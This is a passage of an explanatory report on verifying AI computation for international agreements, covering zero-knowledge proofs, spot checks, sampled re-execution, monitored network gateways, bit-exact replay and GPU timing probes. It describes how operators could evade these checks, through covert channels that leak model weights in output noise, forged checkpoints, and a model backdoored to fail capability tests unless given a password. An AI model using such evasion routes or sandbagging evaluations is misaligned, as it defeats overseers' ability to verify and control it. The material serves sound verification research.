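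Attestation would still be useful to such an agreement inside an enclosure that inspectors trust, because a seal cannot show which software is running. The agreement would need a deadline for installing security updates, after which the verifier rejects reports from older firmware. It would also need a rule for reports already on file. Once researchers publish a flaw like Mior, every earlier report from an affected processor is open to doubt, and the verifier needs some other record of what the machine was doing.

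## Mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly

Unlike an attestation report, a mathematical proof of a computation stays valid if researchers later find a flaw in the processor, because the verifier checks the proof and does not need to trust the machine that produced it. Even if the operator used compromised chips that the verifier could not inspect, a valid proof would still show that the output follows from the program and its inputs. Such a proof is worthwhile only if checking it takes less work than repeating the computation, or if it hides something that the verifier is not allowed to see.

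### Checking a product without redoing it

Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Suppose a prover claims that the product is C. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test:

1. The verifier picks a column r of n random digits, each 0 or 1.
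2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r and compares the two answers.

If C is correct, the answers always agree. The verifier multiplies a matrix by a single column three times, and each time takes n² multiplications, so the whole test takes 3n².

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims a product C whose last entry is 51. If r is (1, 1), then B times r is (11, 15), and A times B times r is (41, 93). C times r is (41, 94), so the verifier catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both answers are (19, 43) and the verifier misses the error. This false product passes whenever the second entry of r is 0, which is half the time.

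A wrong product C passes one test with probability at most 1/2. Suppose C is wrong in row i and column j, and every digit of r except the jth is fixed. Switching the jth digit from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two answers in row i by the size of the error, so the gap cannot be zero both times. The probability that C passes 20 independent tests is therefore at most 1 in 1,048,576. For n = 10,000, the 20 tests take 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product. If the verifier instead chooses each entry of r from a million possible values, at most one value of the jth entry can make the two answers agree in row i, so a single test is about as reliable as 20.

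The verifier must choose r after the prover has fixed C. A prover who knew r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C. All the methods below depend on this order.

Freivalds's test has two limitations for AI. It checks one matrix product, while a model computes hundreds in sequence with other operations in between. It also requires the verifier to have all three matrices, but developers usually keep their models' weights secret.

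### Checking a sum one variable at a time

In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks the prover a series of random questions, and a prover making a false claim is very unlikely to answer them all convincingly. Many proofs about AI models use the *sumcheck* protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the total of a long list of numbers while the verifier does almost none of the adding.

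For example, the list 0, 1, 2, 6 has a total of 9. The formula h(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. Both parties do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. The prover claims that the total is 9.
2. The prover adds up over y, leaves x open, and sends the result: h(x, 0) + h(x, 1) = 5x + 2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 2 + 7 = 9, as claimed.
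3. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 10. The formula 5x + 2 gives 52, so the prover now has to show that h(10, 0) + h(10, 1) = 52.
4. The prover sends h(10, y) = 32y + 10. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 10 + 42 = 52.
5. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 106, which leaves a remainder of 5. The verifier works out h(10, 3) for itself, also gets 5, and accepts.

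If the prover instead claims a total of 10, it cannot send 5x + 2, which would give 9, so it sends 6x + 2, which gives 2 + 8 = 10. The two formulas agree only at x = 0. When the verifier picks x = 10, the prover has to support another false claim, that h(10, 0) + h(10, 1) = 62. It can send 42y + 10, which passes the next check. But at y = 3 that formula gives 35, while the verifier's own calculation gives 5.

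A cheat has a 1 in 101 chance of getting lucky in each round, so its chance of success over two rounds is at most about 2%. Real systems replace 101 with a prime number of about 77 digits, which makes the chance negligible.

The method saves the verifier no work on a list of four numbers, but a list of a billion numbers needs only 30 variables, so the verifier checks 30 short formulas and calculates h once. The prover still has to go through the whole list. Sumcheck suits neural networks because every entry in a matrix product is a sum.

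### From a program to a short proof

To prove that a whole program ran correctly, the prover first rewrites it as an *arithmetic circuit*, which contains only additions and multiplications. Many neural networks replace negative numbers with 0, but additions and multiplications cannot directly test whether a number is negative, so the prover supplies the number's binary digits and sign as extra inputs. The circuit checks that each digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the digits add up to the number. For more complicated functions, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

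Circuits of this kind work with whole numbers, so the prover must round the model's weights and intermediate values. The proof then applies to the rounded model. This need not matter much in practice. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) found that tables with 65,536 entries changed a standard measure of three language models' predictions by less than one part in 10,000.

Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe how many recent systems turn the circuit into a proof:

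1. The prover commits to its secret inputs, such as the model's weights. The commitment treats them as a formula like h and allows the prover to reveal the formula's value at a single point later.
2. The values in each layer of the circuit are sums over the values in the layer before. Starting from the claimed output, the parties use sumcheck to turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer that feeds it.
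3. When they reach the inputs, the remaining claim concerns one random point. The prover opens its commitment there, and the verifier compares the values.
4. To avoid the conversation, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the hash as the verifier's next random number. The result is a file that anyone can check at any time.

Cryptographers call step 4 the *Fiat–Shamir* transformation. It would be unsafe with only 101 possible values, because a cheat could keep changing its messages until the hash gave a number that hid the error. With a 77-digit prime, this would take far too long.

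Three properties define a zero-knowledge proof:

- *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim can convince the verifier.
- *Soundness* means that a cheating prover with a realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted.
- *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

A proof is also *succinct* if its size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation.

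The worked example of sumcheck is not zero-knowledge, because 5x + 2 reveals something about the list. Practical systems mask such formulas with random numbers that the prover has also committed to. To prove that the masking works, cryptographers show that somebody without the secret could produce a fake conversation that looks just like a real one, so the real conversation cannot reveal the secret. A cheating prover cannot use this method, because it requires choosing the verifier's random numbers in advance.

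### What proofs about AI models cost

The hospital that pays for version 4.1 of a medical model could use such a proof. The operator would prove that the committed weights produced the answer, and the hospital would not have to see the weights or trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The obstacle is the time and memory needed to generate the proof. Sanjaya and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a machine with 192 processor cores. The model took less than a tenth of a second to produce its response for 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Generating the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long, and required 240 gigabytes of memory.

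They used a proof system described in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues). *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes an older system that handles larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) times zkLLM on a consumer graphics card and compares it with the paper's own, much faster spot check. The zkPyTorch figure below comes from a March 2025 company announcement by Polyhedra, *New Compiler, zkPyTorch, Accelerates Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Machine Learning*. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes the newest system.

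| System | Model and number of weights | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | One RTX 3090 GPU | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion | One CPU core | 150 s per token | – | – |
| NanoZK | GPT-2, 124 million | One GPU (projected) | 14 min (projected) | 83 kB | 6 min (projected) |
| zkComposer | VGG-16 image classifier, 15 million | 192 CPU cores | 21 s | 1 MB | 0.8 ms |
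| zkLLMPoT | Llama, 1.1 billion | One A100 GPU | 53 s, plus 138 s once per model | 18 MB | 0.4 s |
| Spot check (weaker guarantee) | Llama-2, 7 billion | One RTX 3090 GPU | 5.8 ms | 3.4 MB | 12 ms |

These figures come from different tests and are only roughly comparable. Qu and colleagues reported less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, while Sanjaya and colleagues reported 147.7 seconds with the same system. Polyhedra reports 2.2 seconds for VGG-16 on a single core, about a tenth of zkComposer's time on 192 cores. The gap is so large that both results should be tested independently. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on synthetic data and added up the results. Wang's GPT-2 figures are projections. The largest complete model block that Wang proved was a sixth as wide as GPT-2's, and it took 94 seconds on a CPU.

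The unit also matters. At 150 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would keep zkPyTorch's single core busy for more than eight hours.

Checking a proof is usually quick, but the six minutes Wang projects for GPT-2 is thousands of times longer than the model takes to run. A verifier who is allowed to see the weights would do better to run the model again. NanoZK makes sense only where the weights must stay secret, and even then the operator sees the customer's question.

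Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 processor threads. They cut the model into sections, committed to the values at each boundary and proved the sections in parallel. Adjacent sections share a commitment, so the prover must start each section with the values that ended the previous one. This made the GPT-2 proof up to 6.84 times faster. If the 64-token test sped up by that much, the proof would still take more than 200 times as long as generating the response.

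### Proving how a model was trained

Training is much harder to prove. In each step, the developer runs the model, works backwards through it to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights. *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, a University of Waterloo group's page about its proof systems, reports one minute of proving per step for a network with 10 million weights. Liang and colleagues cite 882 seconds per step for Kaizen, another system tested on a network of about that size. At these rates, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 69 days with the first system and 2.8 years with Kaizen. The 7-billion-weight Llama is about 700 times larger than either network.

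Anchuri and colleagues note that developers can tolerate slower proofs of training because they train a model far less often than they use it. But the researchers put the usual overhead of a full cryptographic proof at a factor of 1,000 or more. At a factor of 1,000, proving a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion.

zkLLMPoT calls itself a proof of training but proves something cheaper, which is how well the finished model scores on a test:

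1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and an acceptable range.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on them and proves the score.

The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights and a test of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving would take 131 seconds and checking under half a second. They also estimate that the initial commitment would take about half an hour, but the developer needs to make it only once per model.

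The developer cannot adapt the model to texts that it sees only after committing, but it could still prepare for the kind of test. Suppose an agreement bans models that can give detailed help with dangerous pathogens. A developer might train a model to fail such questions unless the prompt contains a secret password, much as Volkswagen's software changed how its cars ran during emissions tests. The proof of a low score would be valid even though the model could give the banned help. The score also does not reveal which data the developer used or how much computing it did, which most proposed limits on training concern.

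### A spot check in milliseconds

The last row of the table is a different kind of check. Anchuri and colleagues published it in March 2026, and it avoids putting the computation into a circuit at all. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function. The list of all the neurons' values for one question is the *trace*. The check works as follows:

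1. After training, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree of the model's weights.
2. The operator answers a question, builds a Merkle tree of the trace and sends the root with the answer.
3. The customer picks a random path that starts at one output neuron, moves to one of the neurons feeding it, and continues back to the input.
4. The operator reveals the values and weights needed to recalculate each neuron on the path.
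5. The customer recalculates them and rejects the answer if any value is wrong.

Committing to the whole trace takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove an answer from the same model on the same machine. Similar models differ little in their early layers, so checking one random neuron would often miss a substitution. The customer therefore checks a complete path.

The formal guarantee covers an operator who runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's trace. If the substitute's answers differ substantially from the right model's, its trace should also differ, and the customer is likely to find a mismatch. The guarantee depends on this statistical pattern, which Anchuri and colleagues observed in image classifiers and two versions of Llama-2, but there is no general proof of it. The guarantee does not cover a slightly compressed copy of the model that gives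 nearly the same answers, even though using one is an obvious way to save money.

A more determined operator could forge the trace. The researchers tried this by automatically adjusting the values until they fitted a chosen output, and none of about 3.5 million paths through the forged traces matched the real model. These tests covered only particular attacks. An operator could do better by changing one neuron in a layer of N and calculating everything after it correctly. Only that neuron would fail the check, and a random path includes it with probability at most 1/N.

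In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a customer would need to check more than 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding the change. If each path needed a full 3.4 MB proof, the proofs would total about 40 GB. The problem is worst for language models, because an operator can alter their output in many subtle ways. Anchuri and colleagues do not solve it.

The spot check has other drawbacks compared with zkLLM. It reveals some of the weights each time, so it is not zero-knowledge. The customer also has to send the random path after receiving the commitment. Using a hash of the commitment to choose the path instead would be dangerous, because an operator who had changed one neuron could make small variations until the path missed that neuron, and would probably succeed on the first attempt.

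A one-in-4,096 chance of detection can still deter small frauds. Under the deterrence condition, the penalty must be at least 4,095 times the gain. If a false answer saves the operator one cent and the customer checks every answer, a penalty of $41 is enough. No realistic penalty would deter a state that needs only one false answer to conceal a serious breach.

Anchuri and colleagues also propose a version for two rival operators, which assumes that at least one of them is honest. If their answers differ, they compare commitments to the trace and repeatedly halve the part in dispute until one small calculation remains, which the customer can do. With 50 million values in the trace, this would take about 26 rounds.

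### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a computation was done correctly cannot show that its inputs were true. A valid proof that the Berkshire plant's emissions total was calculated correctly would still have relied on the same biased readings.

The parties may also have specified the wrong program. If the circuit contains an emissions constant that is five per cent too low, the prover can produce a valid proof for every false total that results. As with attestation, the hospital's specification has to cover the complete prompt and any random numbers the model uses to choose its words.

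A proof also does not show what else the prover computed. Generating large proofs takes a lot of hardware, which gives a data centre an excuse to own the extra chips it would need for undeclared work.

Mistakes in the proof system are another danger. In 2018 an engineer at the company behind Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments, found a flaw that would have let an attacker create unlimited coins. The flaw had been there since the currency's launch in 2016. The company fixed it and saw no sign that anyone had used it, but a forged proof would have looked exactly like a genuine one, without the marks that a broken seal leaves.

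In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked the Fiat–Shamir step. Their program contains the hash function that generates the proof system's random numbers, so it can predict them. This let them produce a proof of a wrong output that passed verification. Sanjaya and colleagues say that limiting the circuit's depth prevents this attack, and they assume that the systems they build on have such a limit. Since the attack needs a specially designed program, the verifier should write the circuit or at least approve it. An agreement could also require proofs from two independently written systems, which would double the work of proving. Neither precaution would help if someone broke the mathematics that both systems rely on.

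### Agreements that could use proofs now

Proofs are already practical for simple arithmetic on secret records. A factory that treats its hourly output as a trade secret could commit to a year of emissions readings and prove that the total is below its limit. The sum takes two multiplications per hourly reading, or about 17,500 for the year, while Wang estimates that one run of GPT-2 takes more than 100 million. The factory should use a commitment designed for such proofs. Wang estimates that checking one SHA-256 hash inside a circuit takes about 25,000 constraints, so hashing each reading separately would take thousands of times more computation than the arithmetic.

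Proofs are also practical for AI decisions that can wait a few minutes. Wang suggests medical, legal and regulatory uses, as well as audits after the fact. An operator need not prove every answer. If it commits to a million answers a day and an auditor then picks 100 at random for proof, the proofs would take about 11 hours on one RTX 3090 at zkLLM's speed. An operator that used the wrong model for 1% of its answers would have a 63% chance of being caught each day.

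*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that operate on blockchains, argues that strong proofs are necessary when agents act alone and the stakes are high. For less risky work, it suggests that a good reputation or a deposit that a cheat would lose may be enough. A chat service could combine a deposit with the millisecond spot check, provided its model's weights are already public.

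For agreements between states, proofs have one clear advantage over attestation, because opening a chip and extracting its keys doesn't help a state forge a proof. Two states could already use something like zkLLMPoT to settle a dispute about how a modest-sized, declared model scores on an agreed test, without either handing over weights. But leading AI models are much larger, and a state can run a forbidden model without declaring it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models after training and finds none adequate when a highly capable state is running the model.

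## Recording a data centre's traffic and re-running a sample

Proving every answer takes too much computation for the largest AI models, but a verifier can learn a lot by checking a few of them. In *re-execution*, the operator commits to a record of all its data centre's traffic, the verifier picks some entries at random, and a secure facility repeats the computation behind them. As with the proofs, the operator must commit before it learns what the verifier will check. Each check takes roughly as much computation as the original run, and the method works with AI chips that companies already own.

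### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction p of the records is false and a check always exposes a false one. A single random check misses with probability 1 − p. All of k independent checks miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an operator who falsifies 0.1% of its records and a verifier who checks 3,200. The chance that none of the checked records is false is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the verifier has a 96% chance of catching the operator. This calculation does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well on ten billion records as on ten million.

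Re-running a sample takes little computing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and handles 6,000 tokens per request. Re-running 3,200 requests would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models.

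Rarer cheating is much harder to catch:

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 3,200 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.99% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 300,000 |

A 27% chance of being caught may still be enough, because under the deterrence condition it deters a prover who would lose at least 2.7 times what it stands to gain. An operator who keeps falsifying 0.01% of its records also faces new checks every day, so its chance of being caught rises to 96% over ten days.

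Sampling is unlikely to catch a violation that fits in a few records. A working draft by Cankaya, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, estimates that 200,000 GPUs would handle about 17 billion requests a day. If one of those requests is for help with a forbidden weapon, checking 3,200 of them has about a 1 in 5 million chance of finding it. The method therefore suits violations that need a lot of computing, such as running a banned model as a regular service.

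The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, but those in the published cost estimate may not be. Servers process requests in batches, and Cankaya's 3,200 requests are 50 batches of 64. This makes little difference if false requests are scattered at random, but an operator could concentrate them so that 0.1% of batches are entirely false and the rest contain none. The verifier then has only 50 chances to find a false batch, and the probability of success falls from 96% to 5%. Drawing each request from a different batch avoids the problem.

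A check may also miss a false record. If checks detect only half of the false records they examine, the effective p is halved, and 3,200 checks have an 80% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of records. Checking more records will not reveal work that was never recorded.

### A gateway that each side can watch

To make the record complete, Cankaya and colleagues adopt Harack and colleagues' idea of a "digital perimeter", which encloses a group of chips that can communicate with the outside world only through monitored links. Each link has a "Secure Gateway Device", usually just inside the point where the data centre decrypts traffic from the internet. If the traffic stays encrypted past that point, the device hashes the encrypted data and the operator stores the keys. A large site would have many devices, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

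Hashing the content of messages is not enough, because an operator can hide information elsewhere. Whoever opens an internet connection chooses a port number for it, for example, and could choose 5000 to mean 0 and 5001 to mean 1. At 1,000 connections a second, this would carry about 10 megabytes a day. Such a hidden route through a monitored link is a *covert channel*. The gateway removes most of them as data passes through:

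1. A device belonging to the prover and one belonging to the verifier generate random numbers together. Each commits to a string of bits before either reveals its own. The joint result has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. Neither side can steer the result.
2. A processor known as an *active warden* overwrites the port number and similar free choices with these random values. It keeps a table so that it can direct replies to the right place.
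3. The warden holds the data packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a message.
4. The verifier's hash processor hashes the contents of an agreed group of packets and sends only the hash towards the verifier, over a separate optical fibre.
5. The prover's equipment re-times the hashes, in case the hash processor tries to signal through their timing.

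At each of these points, a passive splitter gives a copy of the light to the side that does not control the equipment. The prover computes the same hashes from its own data and compares them with what is sent to the verifier. The verifier's equipment checks that the prover has changed only the timing of the hashes. Both sides check that the warden used the agreed random numbers.

A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some light crosses from one to the other. It contains no software or logic, and either side can inspect it under a microscope. Other optical parts let light travel in only one direction, so neither side can use its copy to interfere with the original.

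The two sides therefore do not have to trust any processor in common. If the verifier's hash processor tried to send out a customer's data, the prover would see something other than the expected hash. If the warden let a chosen port number through, the verifier would see that it did not match the coin flips. In Simmons's seismic station, each state similarly relied only on the signing module it had built. Each side still needs some trusted equipment of its own, and both have to accept the splitters and the wiring.

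Another risk for the prover is that short messages, like single emissions readings, are easy to guess from their hashes. Chat services often send an answer one token at a time, and a model may have only about 200,000 possible tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could recover any meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending ten tokens at a time, or hashing 100 packets together.

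### What the gateway would cost and what it would miss

The storage estimate assumes 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with every token in its own 200-byte message. The site would send out 40 gigabytes a second. Over a year, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic and the verifier 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at under 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since bundling tokens and compressing the data would greatly reduce the total.

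The devices should be cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of monitoring a site's outside links would be less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, so storage would be the main expense. A reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash more than 400 gigabits a second using a small part of its capacity. A small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration device.

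So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation, which ran at 39 megabits a second. The 100,000-GPU site would need about 8,000 times that speed. Other researchers have built active wardens for links of 100 gigabits a second, but they assumed that everyone would trust the warden.

Some covert channels would remain. An operator could fake a machine failure partway through an answer and encode data in the stopping point. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs might have 96 genuine failures a day, so an operator could fake that many and send about a kilobit a day without raising suspicion. The order in which packets from different connections leave the site could carry much more, unless the warden fixes both the order and the number of packets from each connection.

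The largest leak is through the AI model's answers. Re-running the model does not always reproduce an answer exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could leak about 0.1 bits per token this way. For 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

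The design also does not limit hidden messages coming in, because users can type whatever they like. It assumes that guards and sensors prevent communication by radio, through power lines or through changes in heat. Specialists have not yet tried to break it. The gateway limits the export of results but does not stop forbidden computing inside the perimeter. This is good protection if the result is a new model, but an operator who only wants to know which of eight weapon designs works best needs to export just three bits.

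### Why repeating a calculation gives a different answer

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A GPU splits each long sum among many units that work in parallel. The split depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU is handling at once. The batch size changes from moment to moment with the number of customers. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured how batch size affects models that turn text into lists of numbers. Changing it altered the results by about one part in ten million in 32-bit arithmetic, and by about one part in ten thousand in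 the less precise 16-bit arithmetic.

Such differences usually don't matter, but when two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can decide between them, and everything the model writes afterwards can differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers sent the same prompt to a large model 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. A verifier who demanded an exact match would therefore accuse honest operators, but accepting any plausible answer would let dishonest operators blame rounding for deliberate changes.

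### Telling noise from cheating

DiFR narrows the range of acceptable answers by making the operator's random choices repeatable. A language model scores each candidate for the next token, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. If the operator and the verifier generate the random numbers from the same starting value, called a seed, they get the same numbers, so only rounding or cheating can make their choices differ.

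Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.21 for "river", 5.20 for "stream" and 3.90 for "car". If the operator's record has "stream", the gap is 0.01, and rounding could easily explain it. If the record has "car", the gap is 1.31, which is suspicious. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs on trusted machines. It can feed in the whole recorded answer at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it token by token.

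Honest operators and verifiers chose the same token more than 98% of the time. After 300 tokens, DiFR almost perfectly distinguished the original model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. The spot check by Anchuri and colleagues could miss this substitution, but DiFR requires whoever runs the check to have the weights. In one model, a slight change to how randomly the software picked tokens was harder to detect when the operator and verifier used different types of GPU, because honest results then varied more.

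A second version compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect the same compressed copy. But it cannot show that the model generated the text, because an operator could write an answer by hand, run it through the right model and submit matching fingerprints.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses shared seeds to catch someone smuggling a model's weights out in its answers, and the estimate of 0.1 bits per token comes from its results. Without the check, a token could carry up to about 17 bits, so the check slows a thief by a factor of more than 100. The check depends on small details of the software. Some programs skip the random draw if only one token is left to choose from. If the operator's program does this and the verifier's doesn't, their random numbers get out of step, and an honest record looks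 false.

False alarms limit what any statistical check can achieve. If a check wrongly flags one honest record in 10,000, a verifier running 3,200 checks a day gets a false alarm about every three days. An operator who falsifies 0.01% of its records would add about as many real alarms, and could hope the verifier had learned to ignore alarms. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes this objection. The draft says the parties must measure typical false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate each one, but it does not specify the procedure.

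### Replaying to the last bit

Cankaya argues that the verifier should not have to tolerate rounding differences at all. Most of them only look random. In Cankaya's tests, unmodified software gave identical results every time if five things stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the model's weights
- the software versions
- the way the operator had divided the model among its chips
- the batch size

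Only the batch size varies while the service is running, so the operator has to log one extra whole number at each step. The exception was some code for compressed models, in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. An agreement would have to ban such code because that order is unpredictable.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of NVIDIA GPU round numbers. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. It is slower than a GPU, but Cankaya's estimates imply that about 30 server processors could re-run the 3,200 sampled requests each day. The program does not yet cover the "mixture of experts" design that most leading models use, in which only parts of the model handle each token, but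 Cankaya expects it to extend to that design because the arithmetic is the same.

If exact replay works at full scale, it closes the largest covert channel, and rounding differences can also reveal hidden requests. An operator who slipped extra requests into a batch would change the batch size, which could change the last digits of the declared answers. But when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting the result. The average prompt on OpenRouter is about 5,400 tokens, so hidden requests might often leave no trace at that stage. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, so an operator who reported the right number of requests could still lie about what they were. In some other software, the content does matter. *Signed but Steerable* found that one kind of compression changed results by up to 0.03 depending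 on the other inputs in the batch.

Operators can instead make their software give the same result at any batch size. Cankaya cites one such system that reduced throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports almost no loss with its V4 model. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that replays tokens in a fixed order and releases them to the user only after the replay matches the original output. Making results independent of batch size simplifies re-execution, but the verifier can then no longer infer the batch size from the output and would need another way to detect hidden requests.

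### Checking a training run

Researchers first proposed re-running training as a way to settle who owned a model. Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced one such method, *proof-of-learning*, in 2021. The developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. It can't require an exact match because rounding can differ between runs. In 2022 other researchers used this tolerance to forge a chain of checkpoints leading to a model they had not trained, with less work than the training would have taken.

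In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed *proof-of-training-data*, a way to test whether a developer trained a model on the data it declared. A model tends to predict text it has just seen slightly better than similar text it has not seen. The verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on the data the developer says came just before it, which takes much less computation than repeating the training. The test could still miss a small addition to the data, such as a few examples that teach the model to respond to a secret password.

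Exact replay would remove the tolerance that the forgers exploited, but it is harder to achieve for training. Cankaya tested only models that were answering requests, and some widely used training code adds numbers in an unpredictable order. DeepSeek already uses predictable alternatives because they also make training more stable. The commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objects that every library, every link between chips and the whole data pipeline would have to be repeatable at once, and that each software update could break this. After an exchange with Cankaya, the commenter accepted that the burden was manageable for answering requests but not for training. Cankaya would start by checking answers and rely on audits of finished models until training checks are ready.

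Sampling is also less efficient for training, which has fewer and larger records. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps of a 100,000-step run, making 1,000 intervals, and uses forbidden data in ten of them. Repeating 100 random intervals gives a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten, but takes a tenth of the compute used for the original training. Saving a checkpoint at every step would cut the compute for each check by a factor of 100. But at 10 terabytes per checkpoint, the developer would have to store 1,000 petabytes, nearly as much as a year of traffic in the gateway example.

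Little of a training run's traffic passes through the gateway, because the data may arrive long before the run starts and the chips then exchange results among themselves. Cankaya estimates that monitoring optical links inside a data centre would add 0.2% to 1.5% to its cost, even if the verifier records only a random sample of the traffic. Many of the shortest links are copper, and a passive splitter cannot copy their traffic, so the makers of switches or signal boosters would have to help.

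A simpler option is to limit how fast small groups of chips can communicate with each other. Training a large model requires constant exchange among thousands of chips, but a small group can answer requests mostly on its own. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from answering requests. An operator could still train a model small enough for one group.

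### Timing what a GPU is doing

An operator might answer every declared request correctly and use the spare capacity for something else. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verifier could detect this without trusting the GPU or the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the GPU a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer arrives late.

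Three of the four probes keep the GPU computing. One consists of puzzles that the GPU can solve only by trying many inputs to a hash function. Another requires long chains of squaring, where each step needs the previous result. The third uses large matrix products, which occupy the circuits that do most AI computation, and the verifier checks them with Freivalds's test. When a language model ran on the same GPU, the GPU took longer to answer the probes, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But these probes use a lot of power and slow down legitimate work if they run continuously.

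The fourth probe tests memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's fast memory with random data, waits a random time, and asks for a hash that the GPU can compute quickly only if the data are still there. When the researchers moved the data to the computer's main memory, the hash took more than 350 milliseconds longer. Running a model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the data out of fast memory and caused a visible delay.

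This probe uses little power, but the random data take up most of the GPU's memory, so the probe suits a machine that is supposed to be idle or running a small model. Cankaya's draft proposes a similar test between jobs, which would fill all the memory in a group of machines with random data to erase anything hidden there. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives.

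Monfared and colleagues describe their probes as indicators, not proof, of what a GPU computed. They show clearly separate timings in their tests but do not measure how often a verifier would raise a false alarm or miss a violation. They also acknowledge that an owner could pass a task to another GPU of the same model. Under an agreement this would be a serious loophole, because one unlisted H100 could answer the probes while the declared one did forbidden work. To prevent this, the verifier would have to control how the GPUs are cabled as well as the clock that times their responses.

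### What exists in hardware

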